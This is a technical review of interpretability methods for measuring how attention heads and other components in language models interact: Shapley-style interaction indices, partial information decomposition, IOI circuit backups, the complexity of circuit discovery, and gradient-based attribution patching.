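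Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the five people, so there was no reason to pull the lever. The model still chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a four-way interaction between those occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence for the interaction because it predicted the effect of a change that SPEX hadn't used.

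The evidence for these assumptions also comes from studies of interactions among inputs. Butler and colleagues examined the largest Fourier terms for 20 examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For a typical large term, more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one input from it were also among the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full fitted model. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that few interactions among input variables are large.

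The results can be hard to interpret even when they predict accurately. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), an outside assessment, accepts the gain in faithfulness but finds that complex logical combinations of words remain hard for researchers to understand. It also points out that human annotators marked a flat set of words, which is a poor standard for judging interactions.

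Heads may not interact in the same way as words. The IOI circuit contains a long chain in which one head's output determines what the next one reads, and a sentence has no equivalent.

### Results on attention heads

In one experiment, Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32 as three separate groups of 96 heads each. For each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads, set the outputs of each subset to zero, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions.

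They then fitted ProxySPEX and an additive model (LASSO, a regression that pushes small scores to zero) to the same data. They used each fitted model to select which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the selections on the remaining 111 questions. The heads selected with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those selected with LASSO in every comparison. The ProxySPEX selections also did better than the best of 5,000 random subsets, and in some cases the pruned model did better than the intact one.

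The paper shows these accuracies in a chart and doesn't state the size of the gain. With 111 test questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a small gain in any one comparison would be weak evidence. The consistency across comparisons is more persuasive, although the comparisons all use the same questions and model.

Butler and colleagues also measured how much of the fitted variation came from interactions. In the early layers, heads contributed almost additively. Interactions mattered much more in the later layers. Most of them were between heads in the same layer, even though a group of three layers has only 1,488 such pairs, compared with 3,072 pairs of heads in different layers.

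The experimental setup may explain some of the pattern. After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads in that layer to compensate, doubling them if half the heads were gone. Removing one head therefore changes the contribution of every other head in its layer, which is an interaction. The rescaling was the same in early layers, so it can't be the whole explanation unless later heads are more sensitive to it. Accuracy is also a yes-or-no measure on each question, which can make additive contributions appear to interact. Repeating the experiment with logit differences and without rescaling would show how much of the pattern remains.

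Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, chose only ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small so that they could measure every subset instead of fitting a model. They used mean ablation and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 subsets. For each pair of heads, they recorded the largest positive and largest negative derivative across its 256 contexts, which are the subsets of the other eight heads. The table averages these values over the pairs in each group and over five sets of prompts.

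| Roles of the two heads | Number of pairs | Largest positive derivative | Size of largest negative derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

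The first three rows contain heads that form a chain, and their derivatives are almost never negative. This agrees with the negative removal interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found between such heads, because the two measures use opposite sign conventions. The duplicate token head and the induction head signal the same repetition by different routes, and their derivative is never positive, as expected for substitutes. Name movers have sizeable derivatives of both signs, which an average could hide. Either some pairs differ from others, or the same pair behaves differently in different contexts.

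These values are extremes over 256 contexts, so they show that an interaction occurs in at least one context, but they may be much larger than its typical size. Aghilar and colleagues calculated the standard indices only for small models trained on synthetic tabular data, so the experiment doesn't show which index would describe these heads best.

### Reading the sign

Before using a published interaction score, a researcher has to know whether it counts restored or removed components. In a fixed context, switching between the two multiplies the derivative by (−1)^(|S| + 1), so scores change sign for pairs and other sets of even size but not for sets of odd size.

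Switching can also change the size of the score, because the starting point changes. In y = 6abc, removing any or all of the components lowers y by 6. Applying the same indices to these removal effects gives the following scores.

| Index | Restoring: each component; each pair | Removing: each component; each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2; 3 | 2; −3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0; 2 | 6; −4 |
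| Faith-Shap | −1; 3 | 5; −3 |

The pair scores of the Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap change only in sign, because both indices weight lightly and heavily ablated contexts symmetrically. Shapley-Taylor scores also change in size, because the index starts from the fully ablated model in one case and the intact model in the other. A published Shapley-Taylor score is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which starting point was used.

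Under restoration, a positive pair score suggests either a chain or two components that must both work, and a negative score suggests substitutes. The sign doesn't show which component comes first, since the score is the same in either order. It can also suggest the wrong relationship. For example, L8H6 and L10H7 would have a derivative of −0.63 in the otherwise intact model, but they aren't backups. Aghilar and colleagues prove, using a three-way parity, that a single signed score per pair can't separate redundancy from synergy in general.

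An averaged index may be the wrong measure for a question about the intact model. The Shapley interaction index gives equal total weight to every possible number of intact components. With all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players, the context in which every other head works normally gets only 1/143 of the weight in a pair's score. A researcher can measure the derivative in that context directly with four runs per prompt. Comparing it with the average shows whether the interaction depends on damage elsewhere in the model.

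## Can shared information be told apart from information that exists only in combination?

A signed interaction score reduces the relationship between two components to one number. If two heads partly duplicate each other and partly work only in combination, the two effects cancel, and the score can be close to zero. Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, is meant to measure them separately. It normally uses recorded values instead of interventions, which limits what it can show about a network.

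### Unique, shared and synergistic information

The method builds on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount we gain by learning the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose that two sources, a and b, carry information about a target t. In a language model, a and b might be the outputs of two heads, and t the right answer. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the total into four parts: information that only a carries, information that only b carries, shared information that we can read from either one (they call it redundancy), and synergy, which is available only from both together. Writing I(a; t) for the mutual information between a and t, the parts must satisfy

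I(a; t) = shared + unique to a

I(b; t) = shared + unique to b

I(a, b; t) = shared + unique to a + unique to b + synergy

If a and b are both copies of a random bit t, each provides 1 bit of information about t, and together they still provide only 1. The first and third equations then imply that b's unique information and the synergy sum to zero. If no part can be negative, both are zero. By the same argument, a's unique information is also zero, so the whole bit is shared.

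Now let a and b be independent random bits and let t be their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. Neither source alone gives any information about t, so the first two equations make the shared and unique parts zero. Together the sources determine t, so the whole bit of information is synergy.

Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

I(a, b; t) − I(a; t) − I(b; t) = synergy − shared

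Interaction information has the same form as the discrete derivative in the empty context, with information in place of the logit difference. It also has the same weakness, which is that shared information and synergy can cancel. Williams and Beer give an example with half a bit of each, where the interaction information is zero. With three sources, its sign also no longer distinguishes synergy from shared information. It is +1 both for three-way parity, which is pure synergy, and for three copies of the same bit.

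### Four unknowns and three equations

The information decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, whereas the three removal effects for two components determine their three Möbius terms exactly. For the copied bit and XOR, ruling out negative parts is enough to determine all four. In general, a researcher has to define one part separately, and the other three then follow.

Williams and Beer define shared information by calculating how much each source reveals about each possible value of the target, taking the smaller amount for each value, and averaging the results. This compares amounts without checking whether the content is the same. Suppose a and b are two independent coin tosses and the target is the pair (a, b). Each source narrows four possibilities to two, which is 1 bit, so the rule gives 1 shared bit even though the tosses have nothing in common. *A Bivariate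 Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the rule doesn't fully capture redundancy.

In 2014, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed defining the unique part instead. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, state the definition as

unique to a = the minimum of I_Q(a; t | b) over all permitted Q

where I(a; t | b) is the information a adds once we have b. A joint distribution Q is permitted if a relates to t, and b relates to t, exactly as in the data. Only the way a and b vary together can differ.

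What a adds to b consists of a's unique information plus the synergy. Minimizing this quantity over every permitted way of combining the two sources removes the synergy. The motive comes from decision theory. How well someone can decide using only one source depends on that source's relation to the target, so unique information should depend only on such relations. For the two coin tosses, the data permit only one joint distribution, in which a adds 1 bit to b. Each source therefore has 1 unique bit, and the shared part is zero.

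Halder and colleagues illustrate the definition with a target of three random bits. Source a contains the first bit, the second bit, and the third bit encrypted with a random key. Source b contains the second bit and the key. The definition gives 1 bit unique to a (the first), 1 shared bit (the second) and 1 bit of synergy (the third, which can be recovered only with both the encrypted bit and the key).

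*Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues, 2024) builds on another definition, in which shared information is what we would learn about t from being told only that at least one of a and b has its actual value. For XOR with a = 0 and b = 0, t is 0. Being told "a is 0 or b is 0" leaves three of the four combinations, and t is 0 in only one of them. The probability that t is 0 therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the shared information is negative, log₂(2/3) or about −0.58 bits.

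The table applies all three definitions to the same examples. Each cell gives the shared part, the unique part of each source, and the synergy, in bits.

| Definition | Copied bit | XOR | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 1; 0; 0 | 0; 0; 1 | 1; 0; 1 |
| Bertschinger | 1; 0; 0 | 0; 0; 1 | 0; 1; 0 |
| Shared exclusions | 1; 0; 0 | −0.58; 0.58; 0.42 | 0.42; 0.58; 0.42 |

Every row satisfies the three equations in every case, so more data wouldn't settle which definition is right. The choice depends on which properties the researcher wants.

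### Why no definition has every desirable property

Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that a decomposition can't keep three properties of ordinary information at once. The first is that no part is negative. The second is a chain rule, by which the shared information about a two-part target equals the shared information about one part plus the shared information about the other, given the first. The third is that relabelling a variable's values changes nothing.

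Their proof needs only two sources, the independent random bits a and b. Let x be their XOR, and let the target be the pair (a, x). If we take a first, the sources share no information about it, because b is independent of a. Once we know a, source a adds nothing about x, so again the sources share nothing, and the total is 0 bits. If we take x first, neither source alone gives any information about it. But once we know x, either source is enough to work out a, so the sources share 1 bit, and the total is 1 bit. The total therefore depends on which part of the target we take first.

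The target in this proof is equivalent to the pair of coin tosses, since a and x together determine b. The two totals, 0 and 1, match the values that Bertschinger's definition and Williams and Beer's give for the tosses. Neither definition can satisfy the chain rule. Shared exclusions satisfies it and gives 0.42 in either order (0.42 + 0, or −0.58 + 1), but some of its parts are negative.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. Matthias and colleagues also show that the chain rule conflicts with the other two even when those two are weakened. Researchers therefore can't expect a better definition to remove the disagreement and have to choose which property to give up.

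A related problem arises with three sources, a, b and c, where c is the XOR of a and b and the target is all three bits. Each source provides 1 bit about the target, but the target contains only 2 bits, so some of the sources must overlap if no part is negative. Yet any two of them are independent and together determine the whole target, just like the two coin tosses, which seem to share no information. Matthias and colleagues use this case to strengthen an earlier impossibility result. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) had shown that Bertschinger's two-source measures can't extend to a non-negative decomposition of the kind Williams and Beer proposed for more sources.

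The number of parts also grows very quickly with the number of sources, because information can be available in mixed ways. With three sources, for example, one part is the information available either from a alone or from b and c together.

| Sources | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

Williams and Beer noted that decomposing the information from eight sources gives more than 5 × 10²² parts. A full decomposition of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit is therefore infeasible, and studies of language models have mostly looked at pairs.

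### A synergistic core in the middle layers

The largest study of this kind, by Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They had models write 100-token responses to six kinds of prompts, from grammar correction to creative writing. Because these measures are awkward to apply to vectors, they recorded only the length of each head's output vector at each token, which gave one series of 100 numbers per head per prompt.

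For each pair of heads, the sources are the two lengths at one token, and the target is the same two lengths at the next token. An extension of the method splits each side into four parts (shared, unique to the first head, unique to the second, and synergistic), which gives 16 combinations. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues kept only the information that is shared at both tokens and the information that is synergistic at both. They averaged each over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

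The researchers found that the middle layers of the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models were mostly synergistic, while the early and late layers were mostly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. The researchers compare it to the human brain, where earlier work found more redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions associated with complex thought.

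They then tested whether the synergistic heads matter. Ablating heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' next-token probabilities more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on competition maths problems more than adding it to a random quarter, and adding it to the most redundant quarter lowered accuracy the least.

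In a training experiment, only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were updated, with five runs for each choice of half. Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5). Under supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

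These interventions are good evidence that the selected heads matter for difficult tasks. They are weaker evidence that synergy is the reason, because the ranking largely follows depth. Damaging the most synergistic quarter of heads mostly damages the middle layers. The random heads used for comparison came from all layers, so they don't control for this, as less synergistic heads from the same layers would. The experiments also didn't compare the effect of ablating heads together with the effects of ablating them separately, so they don't show that the effect of removing one synergistic head depends on whether others are removed.

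The definition of shared information may also matter. The paper gives Williams and Beer's rule, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say the study used a simpler one, the smaller of I(a; t) and I(b; t). Under both rules, two unrelated coin tosses have 1 bit of shared information and 1 bit of synergy about their joint outcome, so attention heads that carry similar amounts of different information could raise both scores.

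In their position paper, Riedl and Rosas are largely favourable to the synergistic-core study, which Rosas also co-wrote. But they caution that it measures each head's synergy only in pairs, so a head that takes part in many three-way combinations, with no synergy in any pair, would look unimportant. They also propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. The synergistic core doesn't meet that standard on its own, because the study measured synergistic information about the heads' own next outputs, not about the model's answer.

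### An entropy study without a target

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, also looked at groups of three. This is the study that scored TinyLlama's 704 heads. Its data are the positions each head attends to most strongly, recorded on 500 school maths problems. For two heads, the score is

H(1) + H(2) − H(1, 2)

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the recorded values are. This is the mutual information between the two heads, so it is never negative, and it involves no target. Every score for three heads was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among trios.

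However, the scores seem to reflect the size of the sample. In BERT's first layer, almost every pair scored 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and therefore the highest score that 500 examples can produce. Two heads reach it whenever neither repeats a sequence of positions across the examples, even if they have nothing else in common. The score of −5.403 given for a trio in GPT-2 fits the same explanation, because if two of the three heads never repeat a sequence, the score reduces to minus the entropy of the third, whatever the heads compute. The sign is also doubtful, because the paper's formula for pairs has the opposite sign to its general formula.

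The scores were somewhat useful for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38. When up to about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. A successful pruning order doesn't confirm that the heads were redundant, since heads that do little would also be safe to remove.

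### Shared information that the model doesn't use

Even a perfect decomposition of recorded activations would not determine how the model uses them. Suppose heads a and b both copy the same random bit from the prompt, so they are equal on every prompt. The table shows four possible models that use these heads, with the effects of removing heads (setting them to 0) on prompts where the bit is 1.

| How the model uses the heads | Outcome y | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both | Interaction |
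|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only a | a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averages them | (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Either suffices | max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both needed | a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Without intervention, a, b and y take the same values in all four models, so any measure calculated from them must give the same result for each model. All three definitions above give 1 shared bit about y, no unique information and no synergy. Yet only one of the four models has a backup. In the first model, both heads carry the same information, but the model reads it from only one of them.

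Two components can also be causally redundant without sharing any information. If a and b are on for every prompt, their outputs never vary and so carry no information, but either might still be able to replace the other.

Researchers can still use recordings to find candidate backup heads, as Gong and colleagues did for IOI with correlations between heads. Confirming that a candidate is a backup requires ablating the primary heads.

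### Defining the parts by intervention

Aghilar and colleagues keep the vocabulary of unique, redundant and synergistic contributions but define each one through ablations. They start from the quantity that Shapley values average, the gain from restoring a head i when a set C of other heads is intact:

gain(i | C) = v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)

The researcher finds the smallest gain over all sets C, the largest gain, and the gain when C is empty. Then

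unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain in the empty context − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − gain in the empty context

The three parts sum to the largest gain. A component counts as redundant if other components can make it less useful than it is alone, and as synergistic if they can make it more useful. Here are the parts for component a in several familiar patterns.

| Pattern | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
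|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, a + b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity, with absent inputs set to 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The OR and AND gates, which have identical Shapley values, now look different. But the definition misses the redundancy in the fourth row. When all three components are on, the model can lose any one of them, yet the redundant part is zero because the definition compares everything with the component acting alone. The same problem could affect name movers, which have backups but also need a signal from the S-inhibition heads before they can do much.

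### The three-way XOR theorem

Aghilar and colleagues argue that no signed score for pairs can replace this decomposition. Their proof uses a model that outputs the XOR of three independent random bits, with any ablated input replaced by a random bit. The expected output is ½ if any input is ablated and 0 or 1 otherwise. The only interaction is therefore the three-way term, which is +½ or −½ depending on the inputs.

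The theorem states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair ±¼. In the decomposition, each input has a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of ½. (These parts use the squared error of the output, which averages ½ when an input is missing.)

The scores of zero depend on the largest set the researcher chose to score. If Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap cover sets of up to three, they assign the whole effect to the trio and give the pairs zero. If they stop at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives ±1/4, the same fractions of a three-way effect as in the earlier example y = 6abc. When the pairs score zero, the effect still appears in the trio's score, which the theorem leaves out of the comparison.

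The theorem shows that pair scores alone can be misleading, though Aghilar and colleagues say it isn't a universal impossibility result. But their own three-number summary has a similar limitation. Each input to a two-input XOR also gets 0, 0 and ½, so the summary can't distinguish a two-way interaction from a three-way one. The labels also depend on the value that replaces an absent input. Parity counts as redundant in the table, where that value is 0, and as synergistic in the theorem, where it is a random bit.

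The method was tested on synthetic data with known structure: one redundant pair of inputs, one synergistic pair, one input that acts alone, and one synergistic trio. Across five runs, the estimates correlated well with the true values for unique contributions (0.98) and for synergy between pairs (0.91). For redundancy, the correlations were only 0.19 for single inputs and 0.26 for pairs, which is a serious weakness if the method is used to find backups.

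### Ten heads from the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 coalitions of their ten IOI heads, so the smallest and largest gains are exact for the prompts they used. Most scores varied by no more than 0.03 between sets of prompts.

| Head | Gain alone | Smallest gain (unique) | Largest gain | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | 0.153 | −1.214 | 0.191 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
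| L10H0 | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.783 | 0.010 | 1.018 |

L10H0 slightly harms the task when the other nine heads are ablated, but raises the logit difference by 0.783 in its best context. This pattern is plausible for a name mover, which depends on other heads to direct its attention to the right name.

A head that opposes others, or that triggers opposition from them, can have a large "redundant" score without being replaceable. L9H6 has by far the largest redundant part of the ten heads, which Aghilar and colleagues connect to backup behaviour. But if other heads merely duplicated L9H6, restoring it would add nothing, so its smallest gain would be zero and its redundant part would be just 0.153. The remaining 1.214 comes from a context in which restoring L9H6 makes the model worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found that removing L9H6 from the intact model improved its performance.

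Aghilar and colleagues describe L10H0 and L9H9 as nearly invisible to ordinary activation patching. They base this only on the gain from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. Other patching experiments give very different scores. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run, it had the largest effect of any head in the model. L9H9 had computed that output from its usual signals, whereas in the coalition experiment it has to compute a new output without signals from the ablated S-inhibition heads.

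For pairs, Aghilar and colleagues count the positive derivatives from the previous section as synergy and the negative ones as redundancy, which is the opposite of this report's sign convention for interactions. By this definition, the induction head L5H5 is synergistic with the S-inhibition heads, which use its signal, and redundant with the duplicate token head L3H0, which supplies the same signal.

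The results were less clear when Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, 23 of which belong to the published circuit. Pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads remained mostly synergistic, with synergy of 0.475 and redundancy of 0.045. Pairs of duplicate token and induction heads now showed both synergy (0.198) and redundancy (0.244), although these values are averages over twelve pairs instead of one. The strongest redundancy they report between heads with different roles is between the negative name movers and the S-inhibition heads, even though neither can perform the other's function.

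The scores of individual heads changed as well. L9H6's gain when restored alone fell from 0.153 to −0.299, and its synergistic part rose from 0.038 to 0.644. Some of this may be sampling error, since measuring every coalition of 26 heads is impractical. But restoring a head "alone" also meant something different in each experiment. In the smaller one, the model's other 134 heads still ran normally, while in the larger one, 16 of those were ablated too. Whether a head counts as redundant or synergistic therefore depends partly on which other heads the researcher includes.

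## What does it cost to measure interactions in a large model?

Testing a single pair of heads takes four runs per prompt. Measuring interactions across a large model takes many more, because researchers don't know in advance which pairs to test, and some interactions appear only when other components are missing too. Testing only a few heads saves runs, but the scores Aghilar and colleagues measured changed when they went from 10 heads to 26.

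### Counting the runs

Testing every pair takes one run of the intact model, one run for each component and one for each pair. The table gives the number of sets of components of each size.

| Components | Number | Pairs | Trios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the IOI circuit | 26 | 325 | 2,600 |
| Heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| The same 144 heads, treated separately at each of 15 tokens | 2,160 | 2,331,720 | about 1.7 billion |
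| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 178 million |

Splitting each head by token position multiplies the number of components by 15 and the number of pairs by about 226. The researcher also has to repeat the runs for each prompt, so testing all pairs of whole heads on 1,000 prompts takes about 10 million runs in GPT-2 small and 525 million in Llama-3.1-8B.

Neurons are far more numerous. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component. Patching them one at a time would take billions of runs, and patching every pair would take more than 10¹⁸.

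All these counts apply only when everything outside the pair or trio stays intact. Measuring interactions in every context requires ablating every subset of components, which takes about 67 million runs per prompt for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone.

### How many samples an average needs

Shapley values and interaction indices average over contexts, so researchers can estimate them by sampling. Suppose that restoring a head always changes the logit difference by an amount within a range of R = 4 logits, say from −1 to 3. We want the average over random orders to within ε = 0.05 logits, with at most a δ = 5% chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values, guarantees this if the number of sampled orders is at least

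R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 16 × 3.69 / 0.005 ≈ 11,800

For one head, each order takes two runs, one just before the head is restored and one just after, for a total of about 23,600 runs. The number of heads in the model doesn't appear in the formula, so a head in a much larger model needs no more samples, although each run takes more compute. Estimating the average over prompts needs no extra runs either if the researcher draws a new prompt for each order.

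To have 95% confidence in the scores of all 144 heads at once, the researcher needs about 27,700 orders, or 4 million runs. A pair's discrete derivative is the difference between two single-head effects, so its range can be twice as wide, which quadruples the number of samples needed. With four runs per sample, one pair takes about 189,000 runs.

These numbers are worst-case estimates, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for values that always fall at the extremes. If the effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, about 400 orders would normally be enough for one head. Methods that adapt to the observed spread, such as the bandit method, can use fewer orders when the spread is small. Large models are still slow to sample. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days for 1,000 orders of Mixtral's experts, and 11,800 orders at that rate would take more than three months.

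### Which questions are hard in general

Averages don't show whether a particular kind of set of components exists, such as a small circuit that works alone or a few components whose joint removal breaks the model. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse how the difficulty of such questions grows with network size. They study multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of layers of neurons, and treat each neuron as a component.

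A problem is tractable in their sense if some algorithm solves every instance in time that grows at most polynomially with the instance's size. No such algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution can be checked quickly, as can a counterexample for a coNP-complete problem.

| Question, for a given input | Difficulty |
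|---|---|
| Can some set of at most k neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer neurons include a member of every circuit that works alone? | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete, but tractable for small groups |
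| Which circuit works alone, and which one of its neurons can it not lose? | Tractable |

A researcher can test a small group of components for redundancy by trying all its subsets, as Aghilar and colleagues did with the 1,024 subsets of ten heads. Each additional component doubles the number of subsets to try.

The first five problems generally stay hard even when the network or circuit is restricted, for example to a small number of layers. Finding a small circuit that matches the model on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs. Counting the circuits that work alone is also intractable, so there is no generally efficient way to determine how many alternative circuits a network contains.

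The first four questions remain hard even when approximate answers are acceptable. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer, as well as ones that can come within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that use randomness or are allowed to fail occasionally. Whether the redundancy question has a useful approximation remains open.

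The last question in the table is easy because it only requires finding a working circuit with at least one component it can't lose. If we remove components one by one, in any order, the output must go from right to wrong at some step, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that step works, but it fails without the next component. Binary search finds such a step in about eight tests for 144 components. The circuit may still contain many other components that are unnecessary.

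Adolfi and colleagues argue that common search methods succeed partly because they solve this easier problem. One example is ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which applies the greedy search described earlier to a model's edges. Solving the easier problem would explain why ACDC's circuits are often larger than necessary and vary with the settings.

These theorems rule out a method that is both fast and correct on every network, including networks built to be difficult. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a poor search method could give the same results on an easy problem.

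Researchers can also work around the theorems in practice. They can translate NP-complete problems into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist. Many of the proofs also require an exact match in output, whereas researchers usually accept a circuit that preserves most of the logit difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs for future work.

### Estimating patches from gradients

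The most widely used shortcut replaces the patched runs with a gradient. In attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and then calculates how sensitive the outcome is to every activation in one of the runs. The estimated effect of a patch is

(new activation − current activation) · (gradient of the outcome with respect to that activation)

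Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component using two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so actually patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda therefore estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times.

The method gives no information about how patched components combine. When two components are perfect backups for each other, as in the earlier example of a dormant backup, both gradients are zero in the intact model. The linear approximation therefore correctly predicts that removing either one alone will do nothing, but it also wrongly predicts that removing both will do nothing. Nanda recommends the method for generating hypotheses but says it is badly suited to experiments that patch several components to see how they work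 together.

Gradients can also misjudge single patches. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes and correct for them in a method they call AtP\*.

The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and one gets 99.9% because its score is 7 units higher. A patch that lowers that score by 14 units moves almost all the attention to the other position. But the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a change of only about 1.3 percentage points. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

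The second cause is cancellation. If a component adds 1.00 to the outcome directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect part, making it −0.99, shrinks the estimate to 0.01. AtP\* therefore runs one backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer responsible for the cancellation reveals the direct effect.

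Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the runs needed to find the most important components and confirm each one by ordinary patching. Attribution patching did much better than the alternatives they tried, and the corrections reduced the number of important components it missed. But they defined importance as the effect of patching one component alone. A perfect backup has no such effect, so even an error-free estimate would miss it.

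Results on the IOI backups are consistent with this. Gong and colleagues report that AtP\* found the eight documented backups with an average precision of 0.098, where random ranking would give about 0.06. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, reached 0.557, and the compute it needs grows only linearly with the number of heads.

Researchers can use gradients to estimate interactions if they calculate them in more than one state of the model. A gradient calculated with head A ablated estimates the effects of all the other heads in A's absence, and subtracting the estimates from the intact model gives A's estimated interaction with each of them. In GPT-2 small, 145 gradients per prompt could screen all 10,296 pairs of heads. Gong and colleagues did this for one ablated group, the name movers, and identified the backups almost as well as with real ablations. They did not test whether the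 method works as well for every pair, and it could still miss a backup that is itself saturated.

### Interactions as a bias in random patching

Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for components that AtP\* missed. They patch random subsets of the remaining components, including each one with probability p, and compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a component with the average effect of those that don't. If components interact only in pairs, the expected result is

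separate effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all the others)

They treat the second term as a bias and keep it small by choosing a small p. In the earlier model y = 2 max(a, b) + c, the formula gives 2p for the variable a, the same as that variable's fitted score.

The formula also suggests a test for interactions that takes little compute. A researcher can repeat the experiment with a different p and use the change in a component's score to estimate the sum of its interactions. Each run provides data on all components at once, so the number of runs needed doesn't depend directly on the number of pairs. But positive and negative interactions can cancel in the sum, and the effect of a small change in p would take many samples to detect.

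### Learning which edges to remove

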